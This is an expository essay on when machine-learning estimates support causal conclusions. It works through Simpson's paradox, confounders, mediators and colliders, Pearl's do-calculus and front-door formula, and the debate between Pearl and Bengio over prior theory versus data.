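# Causal conclusions from machine-learning estimates, with and without prior theory

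## The question, with a worked example

Causal inference is the part of statistics concerned with what would happen if somebody changed something, such as whether a drug helps patients recover or whether a lower speed limit would save lives. Machine learning is mostly used for prediction. A learning algorithm uses recorded cases to fit a function that predicts one variable from the others, and people judge the function by how accurately it predicts new cases. Many of them then look up which inputs the function relies on, or change an input and see how the output moves, and report what they find as a fact about causes.

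Researchers disagree about when that step is legitimate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose diagrams and notation much of the field now uses, holds that no amount of data yields a causal conclusion unless the analyst brings causal assumptions to it. His critics think he overstates how much the analyst must assume beforehand, or what form the assumptions must take. The dispute often conflates whether data can replace prior theory with whether data can suggest a theory to be tested by other means. Someone who thinks data can't replace theory may still think data are an excellent source of theories.

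A review of Pearl's popular book *The Book of Why* in Boston Review gives a simple example of the difficulty. Suppose red cars have more accidents per year than other cars. Perhaps other drivers misjudge the speed of red objects, thrill-seekers like red, or people who buy red cars enjoy driving and spend longer on the road. Any of these would produce the same correlation, but only the first would give a buyer worried about accidents a reason to avoid red.

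### Eight hundred people

The same problem appears in full in a table small enough to check by hand. Suppose 800 people fall ill and 400 of them take a drug. For each person, we record whether they recover and the value of a variable Z, which is either 1 or 0 and which we leave undefined for now.

| | Recovered, took the drug | Recovered, did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | −10 points |
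| Z = 0 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | −10 points |
| Everyone | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | +15 points |

People who took the drug recovered more often overall but less often at each level of Z. This happens because three quarters of them have Z = 1, compared with one quarter of those who didn't take it, and people with Z = 1 recover far more often with or without the drug. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a similar example with 80 patients, in which the recovery rate with the drug is 10 percentage points higher overall but 10 points lower among men and among women.

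People use the word "estimate" for three quite different things a machine-learning model can give them here.

The simplest is a prediction. Given a person's drug status and Z, the best forecast of recovery is the proportion who recovered in the matching cell, which is 70, 80, 20 or 30 per cent. Any model that is flexible enough and trained on enough data would converge on those four numbers. Without the Z column, it would converge on 57.5 and 42.5 per cent. Both sets of forecasts are correct for people who take the drug, or don't, in the ordinary course of things.

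Then there are importance scores, which measure how much a model relies on an input. In a common version, permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one column at random and records how much worse the predictions get. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

FI = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where L is the prediction error, X̃ⱼ the shuffled column and X₋ⱼ all the others. With squared error, the best model of the table scores 0.005 for the drug and 0.125 for Z, a ratio of 25 to 1. The scores have no sign, so nobody could learn from them whether the drug helps or harms. They can also mislead about mere association. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that predicts an outcome as x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and neither has anything to do with the outcome. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation,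 the expected error rises from 1 to 3, and a useless input gets a score of 2.

Other scores divide a single prediction among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and finds that all of them depend on choices such as how to define an input's absence. It also finds that most compute associations and become causal only under assumptions that users seldom state. Some variants are called "interventional", which can be confusing because the intervention only replaces a number fed to the model. Switching the drug entry from 0 to 1 while holding Z fixed lowers the model's output by 10 points in every row of the table, but this doesn't show that giving somebody the drug would lower their chance of recovery by 10 points.

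Every person has two *potential outcomes*, one with the drug and one without, and the drug's average effect is the average difference between them. Nobody both takes the drug and goes without it, so we can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) therefore treats description, prediction and counterfactual prediction as separate tasks. Counterfactual prediction means predicting what the world would look like if it had been different. For the 800 people, the table gives two candidates for the drug's average effect, +15 and −10.

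### What Z might be

Suppose Z records age, with Z = 1 for people under sixty. Younger people are more likely to take the drug and to recover. Age is then a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Takers recover more often because they tend to be younger, and if age is the only confounder, the drug's effect is −10.

Suppose instead that Z records blood pressure a week after the first dose, with 1 for normal. Z is now a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The drug raises the share of patients with normal pressure from 25 to 75 per cent, which by itself would raise recovery by 25 points. It also lowers recovery by 10 points through some other route, perhaps a toxic side effect. If nothing confounds the comparison, the total effect is +15 points. A doctor who compared only patients with equal blood pressure would miss the benefit she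 prescribes the drug for.

Z might instead record whether the person came back for a follow-up appointment. Takers are more inclined to return, and people who have recovered find it easier to travel, so the drug and recovery both cause Z. That makes Z a *collider*, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates this with hospital patients. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough for admission, an inpatient who has one of them is less likely to have the other. The table for the 800 people is reproduced exactly if attendance was 91 per cent among takers who recovered, 53 per cent among takers who did not, 47 per cent among non-takers who recovered and 9 per cent among non-takers who did not. The drug's effect is then again +15 if nothing confounds it, and the −10 is an artefact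 of grouping people by a consequence of the drug and recovery. Calling more people in for appointments would not help anyone recover, even though Z has by far the higher importance score.

A *causal graph* sets out such a story as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Write T for the drug and Y for recovery. All three graphs contain T → Y. The age graph adds Z → T and Z → Y, the blood-pressure graph adds T → Z and Z → Y, and the appointment graph adds T → Z and Y → Z. Each fits the table perfectly, because one can split up the joint distribution of three variables in any order:

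P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z) = P(t) P(z | t) P(y | t, z) = P(t) P(y | t) P(z | t, y).

Each of the three graphs gives its own product, and the three products are equal in every cell. So anything an algorithm extracts from the table, such as accuracy, importance scores or a fitted curve, would be the same under all three stories. Pearl credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing, in 1981, that with identical figures, the combined table can be the right one to use in one context and the separate tables in another. They had no agreed way to express what the context supplied, and Pearl uses the graph to express it. With a single candidate variable Z, one should compare within levels of Z if the treatment does not affect Z and Z blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome.

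### Intervening and adjusting

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the system, as an experimenter does. Pearl writes setting T to t as do(T = t). P(y | t) is the recovery rate among people who happen to take the drug, while P(y | do(t)) is the rate if everyone were given it. The two rates belong to different levels of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation.

If Z is the only confounder, the observed figures are enough to calculate the rate under intervention. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, derive the result by replacing a single piece of the model. In the age graph the data come from p(z) p(t | z) p(y | t, z). An intervention removes the mechanism by which people ordinarily come to take a dose, p(t | z), and puts in a new one, q(t), that has no connection with z. The rest stays as it was, so the new distribution is p(z) q(t) p(y | t, z). Fixing t and summing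 over z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z).

Half of the 800 have Z = 1, so the drug gives 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 45 per cent, and going without gives 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. The effect is −10 percentage points. The ordinary conditional rate P(y | t) is the same sum with weights P(z | t), the age mix among people who chose the drug, and that difference accounts for the whole gap between −10 and +15. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' aspirin example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and have longer headaches, so the expected duration rises with the dose even with aspirin's effect set to zero.

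Whether the formula is valid depends on the causal graph. An analyst who applied it to the blood-pressure story would get −10 again, but the total effect there is +15.

A *randomised experiment* makes the replacement physically. If a coin decides who takes the drug, age and the patients' other characteristics have no influence on the choice, and the arrows into T disappear. A large trial in this population would find 45 against 55 per cent if Z is age, and 57.5 against 42.5 if Z is blood pressure or attendance. The experimenter can interpret the result without a graph of the disease, provided she knows that only the coin determined the assignment. Trials are expensive, and some are unethical. As Boston Review observes, nobody may randomly assign infants to a lifetime of smoking.

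### Identification and estimation

The example also separates two problems that the phrase "causal estimate" does not distinguish. *Identification* means showing that one could compute a causal quantity from unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions. *Estimation* means computing an identified quantity from the finite sample available.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, state the identification condition that any two possible states of the world generating the same distribution of data must also have the same value of the quantity in question. The 800-person table does not meet this condition, because the age world and the blood-pressure world generate the same data but differ by 25 points. They prove that no procedure can then be reliable in both worlds. Suppose some procedure, given enough data, almost always came within 12 points of the truth in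 either world. Because the data follow the same distribution in both, a single answer would often have to lie within 12 points of both −10 and +15, which is impossible because those values are 25 points apart. More data from the same source, a better model or a more capable AI would not help, but a new design, a stronger assumption or outside evidence would.

Estimation begins once the analyst has settled on a graph. Under the age story, 800 people give an effect of −10 with a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 80,000 people in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about a third of a point. The standard error around +15 would fall just as fast, so more data makes both answers more precise without making either more likely to be right. Machine learning is also usually useful at this stage. If Z were two hundred columns instead of one, most cells of the table would be empty,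 and a flexible learner could still estimate P(y | t, z) where counting fails. Its accuracy doesn't show whether those were the right columns to hold fixed.

The problem also arises with variables that are not yes-or-no. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) presents four datasets of 100 points each, with a measured factor Z that plays a different role in each. In all four, the slope of outcome on exposure is 1 and the correlation between exposure and Z is 0.7. Neither these statistics nor a plot of the points reveals which role Z plays.

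| Role of Z | Slope ignoring Z | Slope adjusting for Z | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 directly |
| M-bias | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

In the last row, Z causes neither the exposure nor the outcome. It has two unmeasured causes, one of which also causes the exposure and the other the outcome, so Z is a collider that looks like an ordinary background variable. The adjusted slopes in the collider and confounder rows are nearly the same, but adjustment is correct only in the confounder row.

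### What counts as prior theory

Everything that allowed a choice between −10 and +15 came from outside the table. People in this dispute call such material "theory", "assumptions", "background knowledge" or "design", and they often misunderstand one another because they mean different parts of it. There are four kinds of this material.

*Subject-matter assumptions* are claims about the particular case, such as that age influences who takes the drug, that the drug does not change anybody's age, and that no other important common cause has gone unmeasured. The arrows in a causal graph usually come from these assumptions. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, tells researchers to base the arrows on existing literature, theory and fieldwork, not on correlations in the data under analysis.

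*General assumptions* concern how causes show up in data, whatever the topic. The adjustment formula uses one, that changing how people come to take the drug leaves the other mechanisms intact. Another is faithfulness, the assumption that when two variables are independent in the data, this is because of the graph's structure and not because effects happen to cancel. Algorithms for causal discovery, which infer parts of a graph from data, commonly rely on faithfulness. It doesn't help with the 800 people, because every pair of variables in that table is associated, with or without the remaining variable held fixed, and so these algorithms have no independence to use.

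*Design knowledge* is knowledge of how the data came about, such as that a coin flip assigned the drug or that one measurement preceded another. It can be easy to get and still rule out a surprising amount. If the records show that Z was fixed before anyone took the drug, we can reject the blood-pressure and appointment stories. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues adjusted only for versions of Z measured before the exposure, they got correct total effects in the collider, confounder and mediator cases. The M-bias case still gave 0.88, because a variable of that kind can bias the estimate even when it precedes the exposure. They add that several statisticians think pure M-bias is rare in practice. A more common problem is that time order cannot rule out a common cause that nobody recorded.

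The *choice of variables* is the easiest to overlook, because it happens before anyone opens the dataset. The table has a Z column because somebody thought Z worth recording and chose where to split it. Without that column, the table would show only the +15 difference. *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data* (Wheeler 2018) reports the philosopher Sabina Leonelli's study of FlyBase and WormBase, databases on laboratory organisms. She found that their curators use a good deal of prior theory, including knowledge of existing causal connections, to prepare the data for reuse. An analyst who downloads such a database without a hypothesis of her own may still be relying on other people's hypotheses.

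### More data

These distinctions became pressing when datasets grew very large. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008), then editor of *Wired*, argued that the method of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote, and later, "Correlation supersedes causation." His two main examples were Google, which ranked web pages and matched advertisements without any account of why people link or click, and the biologist Craig Venter, who identified thousands of unknown species from gene sequences alone. Wheeler recounts that a favourite example among others who shared this view was Google Flu Trends, a 2008 model that forecast influenza from search terms, with a reported success rate of 97 per cent and a ten-day lead over the official US figures.

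Most of these are predictions or descriptions, and for those Anderson had a point, because the forecasts from the 800-person table are right whatever Z is. He also softened the claim soon afterwards in an interview, WNYC Studios' *Search and Destroy*, where he asked to delete the word "obsolete" and said that causation and theory would follow some day. But in the same interview he suggested that the Google approach might "allow us to act in the absence of knowledge". The example shows the problem with this suggestion, because acting means intervening, and somebody who must decide whether to hand out the drug needs to know which of the two numbers applies.

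The political scientist Rocío Titiunik (2015) addresses the claim in *Can Big Data Solve the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference?*, asking separately what adding rows and adding columns to a dataset can do. More rows make estimates more precise, but they don't correct an estimator that converges on the wrong value. The bias from an omitted variable, for example, stays the same size however many cases one adds.

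Adding columns is more promising, since an analyst can adjust for a confounder that has been measured. Titiunik's test case is whether sitting members of the US House of Representatives win re-election because they are strong candidates or because office gives them an advantage. Even if an analyst controlled for all of a politician's speeches, messages, press coverage and travel, the comparison would be valid only if the columns included every variable that matters and none that the treatment had affected. A small dataset needs the same assumption. She asks whether even that record would capture how a candidate kisses babies at rallies or connects emotionally with voters. She argues that without a theory and a research design, there is no way to know when to stop adding variables. Controlling for one column too many can also remove a real effect from the estimate, as in the blood-pressure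 example. When there are more columns than rows, the available methods need a further assumption, typically that only a few of the variables matter.

She still did not dismiss large datasets. They make new things measurable, which lets researchers test a wider range of theories, and they are good for searching. Geneticists may screen thousands of genes to find the few most likely to be linked to a disease, then design trials around those few.

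## Pearl's argument that data need a causal model

Pearl's framework gives an exact answer to Titiunik's question of when to stop adding variables, if one already has a causal graph. Pearl came to such graphs from probability. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, diagrams that a computer uses to revise the probability of some facts when it learns others. People who drew them usually pointed the arrows from causes to effects, and Pearl believed this was just a habit of thought. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie call that view a mistake. A network of probabilities can't distinguish between the three stories about the 800 people.

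### One model, three kinds of question

Pearl's replacement is the *structural causal model*. It consists of a function for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the analyst leaves unexplained, and a probability distribution over those background factors. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

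The two sides of the functions are not interchangeable, even though the functions look like ordinary equations. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces this reading to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who drew arrows beside his equations in the 1920s because algebra doesn't distinguish causes from effects. If a symptom's severity equals β times the disease's severity plus other factors, rearranging the equation to put the disease on the left makes the symptom seem to cause the disease.

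The age explanation for the 800 people can be written in this form. U_Z, U_T and U_Y are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and U_Y represents all influences on recovery other than age and the drug.

Z = 1 if U_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0

T = 1 if U_T < 0.25 + 0.5Z, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.3 + 0.5Z − 0.1T, otherwise 0

Running the three equations unchanged reproduces the table. The table's recovery rates describe what we see, which is the lowest rung of the *ladder of causation*.

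The middle rung concerns the effects of actions. To find the recovery rate if everyone takes the drug, we replace the equation for T with T = 1 and leave the other two unchanged. The rate comes out at 45 per cent, as it did from the adjustment formula, but now we can see what justifies that formula. Pearl assumes that the equations are *autonomous*, meaning that one can be changed without changing the others. A model without this property could fit the table perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions.

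The top rung concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a young patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it. Since she did not recover with Z = 1 and T = 1, her background factors, U_Y, must be at least 0.7. With T set to 0 and U_Y unchanged, she would recover if U_Y were below 0.8. The values from 0.7 to 0.8 make up a third of the range from 0.7 to 1, so the probability that she would have recovered without the drug is one third.

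No trial could give us that number. Suppose untreated patients instead recover when U_Y is above 0.7 − 0.5Z, with everything else unchanged. Every cell of the table and the result of any trial would stay the same, but this patient would now certainly have recovered without the drug. Pearl (2019) points out in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that we can't rerun an experiment on people who have already had the treatment. With a full model, we can answer all three kinds of question. With observational data alone, we can answer only the lowest kind, and even if we add trials, some questions of the top kind remain open.

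### Choosing what to hold fixed

Analysts rarely know the functions. Much of Pearl's technical work shows what they can still conclude using the graph, without specifying the form of the equations.

Pearl's basic tool is d-separation, a rule for working out from the arrows which variables are independent. A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider already blocks the path, and holding it or one of its effects fixed removes that block. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are independent once we hold the set fixed.

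Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, uses it to state the *back-door criterion*, which extends the earlier rule for a single Z to any set of measured variables. The set must contain nothing that the treatment affects and must block every path that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The adjustment formula then holds with the whole set in place of Z.

This can require some care. Pearl and Mackenzie describe a study by Andrew Forbes and Elizabeth Williamson of whether smoking causes asthma in adults. In a simplified version of the graph, childhood asthma has two causes, the parents' smoking and an unmeasured predisposition. Parents who smoke also make their children likelier to smoke, the predisposition also causes adult asthma, and childhood asthma influences whether somebody takes up smoking. An analyst who ignores childhood asthma leaves this path open:

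smoking ← childhood asthma ← predisposition → adult asthma

Holding childhood asthma fixed blocks it, but opens another, on which childhood asthma is a collider:

smoking ← parents' smoking → childhood asthma ← predisposition → adult asthma

So she has to hold the parents' smoking fixed too. In the fuller graph she also needs to adjust for bronchitis, sex and socio-economic status, but not the parents' asthma. Forbes and Williamson found a small, statistically insignificant association in the raw data, and adjustment made it even smaller. The graph shows which columns to use, so Titiunik's problem of when to stop goes away. But this works only if the graph is right about the predisposition, which nobody measured.

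### Smoking, tar and cancer

Sometimes no set of measured variables satisfies the criterion. Suppose, as some people once argued, that a gene gives people both a craving for nicotine and a tendency to lung cancer. Nobody has measured the gene, so the path smoking ← gene → cancer stays open. Pearl showed that researchers can still estimate the effect of smoking on cancer by also measuring tar in the lungs, if smoking causes cancer only through tar and the gene influences tar only through smoking.

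Take some invented figures, in which half the population smokes.

| | Have tar deposits | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar | Cancer rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 31% | 21% | 30% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 19% | 9% | 10% |

Cancer is 20 percentage points more common among smokers than among non-smokers. The first step in estimating how much of this difference smoking causes is to estimate its effect on tar. The only back-door path from smoking to tar runs through the gene and then cancer. Cancer is a collider on that path and blocks it, so the comparison of tar in smokers and non-smokers is not confounded. If everybody were made to smoke, 90 per cent of people would have tar deposits, compared with 10 per cent if everybody were prevented from smoking.

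The next step is to estimate the effect of tar on cancer. The back-door path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer is open, but holding smoking fixed blocks it. The adjustment formula averages the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers, weighted by their shares of the population. If everybody had tar, the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 31 + 0.5 × 19 = 25 per cent. If nobody had it, the rate would be 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × 9 = 15 per cent.

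It remains to join the two links. If everybody smoked, 90 per cent would have tar and face a rate of 25 per cent, and the other 10 per cent would face a rate of 15, which makes 24 per cent overall. If nobody smoked, the rate would be 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 15 = 16 per cent. Smoking therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 points and the gene for the other 12. In symbols, with x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, this is the *front-door formula*:

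P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The gene does not appear in it, so the analyst has corrected for a confounder without measuring it or needing to establish that it exists.

She needs assumptions about tar to get this result. Pearl and Mackenzie report that the Berkeley statistician David Freedman thought the graph unrealistic in three ways. One was that a smoking gene might also affect how the body clears foreign matter, which would put an arrow from the gene to tar. The objection matters because a hidden factor that influences smoking, tar and cancer could produce the whole table even if smoking had no effect on cancer, in which case the right answer would be 0 points instead of 8.

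The front-door method has done better than back-door adjustment in at least one real comparison. Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin checked both against a randomised trial in a case where the likely hidden confounder was people's motivation. Back-door estimates missed the trial's results by hundreds or thousands of dollars, while front-door estimates came within the trial's margin of error for men and almost matched it for women. Pearl and Mackenzie add the condition that the hidden cause must have only a weak effect on the variable between the treatment and the outcome. In their list of corrections, they say the front-door method may become a "useful alternative" to trials, rather than the serious competitor they predicted in the first printing.

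### The rules of do-calculus

Both formulas are special cases of a more general procedure called *do-calculus*, which consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(·), with the aim of reaching one that contains only ordinary probabilities. Each rule applies when X and W together block every path between Z and Y in an altered copy of the graph, where X, Y, Z and W are groups of variables.

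Rule 1 lets the analyst drop an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w).

The altered graph has no arrows into X, because the intervention cuts X off from its usual causes. The rule amounts to applying d-separation to this graph, which represents the system after the intervention.

Rule 2 lets her treat an action as an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w).

The analyst erases the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z, which leaves only back-door paths between Z and Y. If all of these paths are blocked, observing Z at some value and setting it to that value give the same probabilities for Y.

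Rule 3 lets her drop an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w).

She erases the arrows into X, then the arrows into each member of Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of anything in W in the resulting graph. She keeps the arrows into the other members of Z, because observing W gives information about them. If no open path remains between Z and Y, setting Z cannot change Y.

The tar calculation uses rules 2 and 3. Rule 2 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z | x). To combine the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer, the analyst also needs P(y | do(x), z), the cancer rate among people with a given amount of tar when smoking is set by intervention. Rule 2 replaces observing tar with setting it, giving P(y | do(x), do(z)). Rule 3 then removes do(x), because smoking can no longer affect cancer once tar is fixed. Rules 2 and 3 together also justify adjusting for smoking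 when estimating the effect of tar on cancer.

At a Berkeley seminar in 1993, Pearl offered $100 to anyone who could derive the front-door formula without these rules. Pearl and Mackenzie say that the economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto later derived it with standard tools, in eight pages.

When he published the rules, Pearl did not know whether they could derive every effect that a graph makes computable. By the time of his 2019 article, there were algorithms that, for any given graph, either derive the effect or report that it can't be computed. The simplest case where they fail is a treatment and an outcome that share an unmeasured common cause, with no other variables recorded. Adding arrows to a graph never makes an uncomputable effect computable, as long as the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the equations.

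### Fitting data and interpreting data

Pearl has also argued against those who hope to do without a graph. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) maintains that a system which only optimises some property of the observed data stays on the lowest rung. Some defenders of deep learning had replied that their methods do more than fit curves, because they guard against overfitting. Pearl answers that the choice of objective makes no difference, as the table of the 800 people illustrates. He exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where causal questions matter less.

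In the same paper, Pearl wrote that no learning machine then operating could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" Chatbots now answer that question readily. They learned from text in which people had already written down experiments, policies and causal beliefs, so they don't contradict his point about passive measurements. But they do show that "fitting data" can mean fitting more than records of who smoked and who got cancer.

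Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, challenges the view that all knowledge comes from observed data, whether through one's own senses or through culture and genes. He had heard a lecturer say this and noticed that the audience found it obvious. The view implies a research programme in which something as simple as an amoeba interacts with its surroundings and mutates until, in time, it becomes an Einstein. Pearl calls this approach *data fitting*, the belief that the secret of rational decisions lies in the data themselves. He gives three arguments for preferring *data interpreting*, which uses data to help understand the processes that generated them.

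Pearl's argument from *expediency* is that learning from data without theory is slow, like evolution, in which most mutations are useless. Decision-makers often have few data and little time. In the Covid-19 pandemic, they had to act on sparse, unreliable reports and relied mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread. Theory also helps researchers choose which data to collect and which experiments to run.

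Pearl's argument from *transparency* is about how knowledge is stored. However people acquire knowledge, they must store it in a form that saves them from rediscovering it each time they have a question. Only some forms support answers about interventions. In an earlier version of the essay, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (UCLA Causality Blog, 2020), Pearl wrote more bluntly that a store of conditional probabilities does not allow anyone to predict the effects of actions, a sentence he later dropped.

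The argument from *explainability* is that people who use the results to choose policies, assign blame and make sense of things think in causal terms, so researchers should learn the language of cause and effect whatever methods they use to fit data.

Pearl allows that knowledge may have "evolved spontaneously from raw data" and that radical empiricism may be a valid model of evolution, but he considers it a bad strategy for research. Given these concessions, his three arguments can't show that prior theory is necessary. Expediency depends on the time and resources that learning takes, and these can change. If evolution was slow, a faster process with more data might produce such knowledge sooner. Explainability concerns how to report a conclusion, and one can report a false conclusion in causal language. Transparency comes closest, because anyone who wants to predict the effects of actions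 needs a causal representation, but this doesn't show that she has to start with one.

Pearl suggests in a footnote that even a machine with unlimited learning might not be able to rediscover the human conception of the world. He says accidents such as meteorite storms or volcanic eruptions may have helped shape that conception, and the sense data from those events may no longer exist.

### The baby, the chimp and the needle

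The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote to Pearl about the essay in August 2020, and the UCLA Causality Blog published the exchange. Bengio accepted that a scientist with strong knowledge should combine it with data. He was more interested in cases where nobody supplies the knowledge: a child under three, a chimpanzee learning how its environment works, a robot that must manage without human theories, or an AI meant to discover concepts that humans lack. Such learners observe the effects of their own and others' interventions. Bengio wrote that "these observations are still data", though of a richer kind.

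He also argued that this harder problem is worth studying even when human knowledge is available, because that knowledge is sometimes wrong or incomplete, because we would like to understand how minds without language make sense of the world, and because the difficulty might force researchers to find the principles of learning sooner.

Pearl replied that causal modelling offers both knowledge of particular subjects and a general "template" with blanks for that knowledge to fill. In his example, a baby and a chimp exposed to the same stimuli, including what they learn from playing with things, come to understand the world differently because the baby was born with a richer template. He argued that researchers should study the template whether a learner gets it from an expert or discovers it for itself. He added that finding a needle in a haystack is difficult, and close to impossible for someone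 who has never seen a needle.

Bengio agreed, and said he would classify the template under "inductive biases", the assumptions that lead a learning algorithm to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit its data equally well. Pearl resists this in the addendum to the published essay, because he thinks machine learning should supplement causal inference rather than treat causal reasoning as one of its own techniques.

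Both men accept that a learner needs some general assumptions at the start, but causal assumptions differ from others in a way Pearl had described ten years earlier. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2010) observes that a statistician's ordinary prior beliefs matter less and less as the sample grows, while causal assumptions matter as much as ever. Someone who thinks the age story and the blood-pressure story are equally likely, and expects the same figures from both, should still think them equally likely after 80 million patients, whereas a bias towards smooth curves would usually have stopped mattering long before.

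Bengio's babies differ because they act on the world. If researchers assign the drug at random and the recovery rate falls, the age explanation quickly gains support relative to the blood-pressure explanation. With experimental data like this, the influence of a causal assumption can fade as the sample grows, as it can for any other assumption. Pearl's point about sample size therefore holds for passive observation, while Bengio's hope depends on learners that also intervene. These learners still need to know which changes came from outside the system. A child has this design knowledge about her own hand, but a spreadsheet of past events usually lacks it.

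### Arrows inferred from data

A result in Pearl's own technical work seems to go against this argument. His main scholarly book, *Causality*, has a chapter on inferring causes from statistical data that include no information about time order. *A Theory of Inferred Causation* (Pearl, 2013), the online edition of that chapter, presents an approach that he and Tom Verma developed between 1988 and 1992. In the same period, a group at Carnegie Mellon University arrived at a similar theory and nearly identical algorithms.

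The theory uses two general assumptions. *Minimality* is a form of Occam's razor. If two causal structures fit the data and one can produce every pattern of data that the other can, the analyst prefers the less flexible one. *Stability* is Pearl's name for faithfulness. An analyst may infer a causal connection when every structure that satisfies both assumptions contains it.

Suppose an analyst has four unlabeled columns of data, A, B, C and D. She finds that A and B are independent, that each is associated with C and D, and that neither is associated with D once C is held fixed. Since A and B are independent although both are linked to C, C must be a collider between them. If C caused either one, A and B would be associated. If D caused C, or if a hidden factor caused both, C would also be a collider between A and D, and A and D would be independent. They are associated, so C causes D. The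 columns record rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement, but she didn't need the labels to reach this conclusion. She can't tell from the data whether A causes C or only shares a hidden cause with it.

Big Think's review of Pearl and Mackenzie's popular book *The Book of Why* quotes the line "causal questions can never be answered from data alone". Pearl and Mackenzie also write that data cannot make up for a lack of scientific knowledge. But the person with the four columns seems to have answered a causal question without any scientific knowledge of pavements.

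Pearl's 2009 survey reconciles the two. Pearl writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational studies can't test, and a footnote applies this rule to causal discovery. Discovery relies on stability, which he describes as a causal assumption that doesn't depend on the problem at hand. His 2010 article likewise lists faithfulness among the concepts that can't be defined from a probability distribution alone. He is therefore consistent if "data alone" means data without even general assumptions.

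This kind of consistency weakens the slogan. Readers of the popular book will naturally suppose that they need an expert who knows about the disease, the pavement or the labour market. In favourable cases *Causality* requires much less, only a view about how causes in general show up in data. But these cases require the right independences, and the 800-person table has none. A chain, A → B → C, also implies the same independences as a fork, A ← B → C, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them without further assumptions.

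The forum post *Why do minimal Bayes nets often correspond to causal models* raises a further problem. Even if minimality and stability pick out some arrows as the simplest way to encode the independences, that simplicity doesn't guarantee that the arrows predict the effects of an intervention. The theory also has to assume that a structural model with autonomous equations and no loops generated the data. Most scientists would readily accept this for wet pavements, but perhaps less readily for a stock market, where prices and expectations affect each other.

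### Where the graph comes from

Pearl's framework takes the causal graph as an input. The 1995 paper opens with an agricultural problem that shows how researchers construct one. They want to know whether fumigating soil raises oat yields by killing eelworms, but farmers insist on deciding which plots to fumigate, and their choices depend on last year's eelworms, which nobody counted. The researchers draw the graph from what they know, for instance that fumigants act only for a short time and that eelworms present before treatment can affect the oats only through the eelworms present later. Pearl writes that the purpose of his paper is to determine whether such assumptions suffice for calculating the effect, not to validate them.

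The assumptions in a causal diagram lie in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out an influence, while an arrow allows for one that may turn out to be zero. Extra arrows can only make an effect harder to compute, so an analyst who wants a number has an incentive to draw few of them.

Pearl and Mackenzie define knowledge as traces of past experience, including past observations, actions and education. They add that a surprising answer may lead the analyst to improve her model. By that definition, prior theory need only come before the dataset in hand, and earlier data may well have produced it. This claim is more modest than the slogan suggests, and Bengio could probably accept it.

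Data can also be evidence against a graph. In the chain Z → X → Y with independent background factors, Pearl counts seven assumptions, each of which rules out an arrow or a hidden common cause. None can be tested alone, but together they imply that Z and Y are independent at each level of X. If a large sample shows otherwise, at least one of the seven is false, although the data don't show which.

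Testing a graph's implied independences against data is least useful in the cases where people most often want it. The usual graph for a treatment, an outcome and one confounder has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independences to test. Pearl says that the estimate then "must lean entirely on the assumptions". If the true structure differs but fits the data equally well, the error can be large. A sensitivity analysis, which recomputes the estimate under departures from the assumptions, can sometimes indicate how large.

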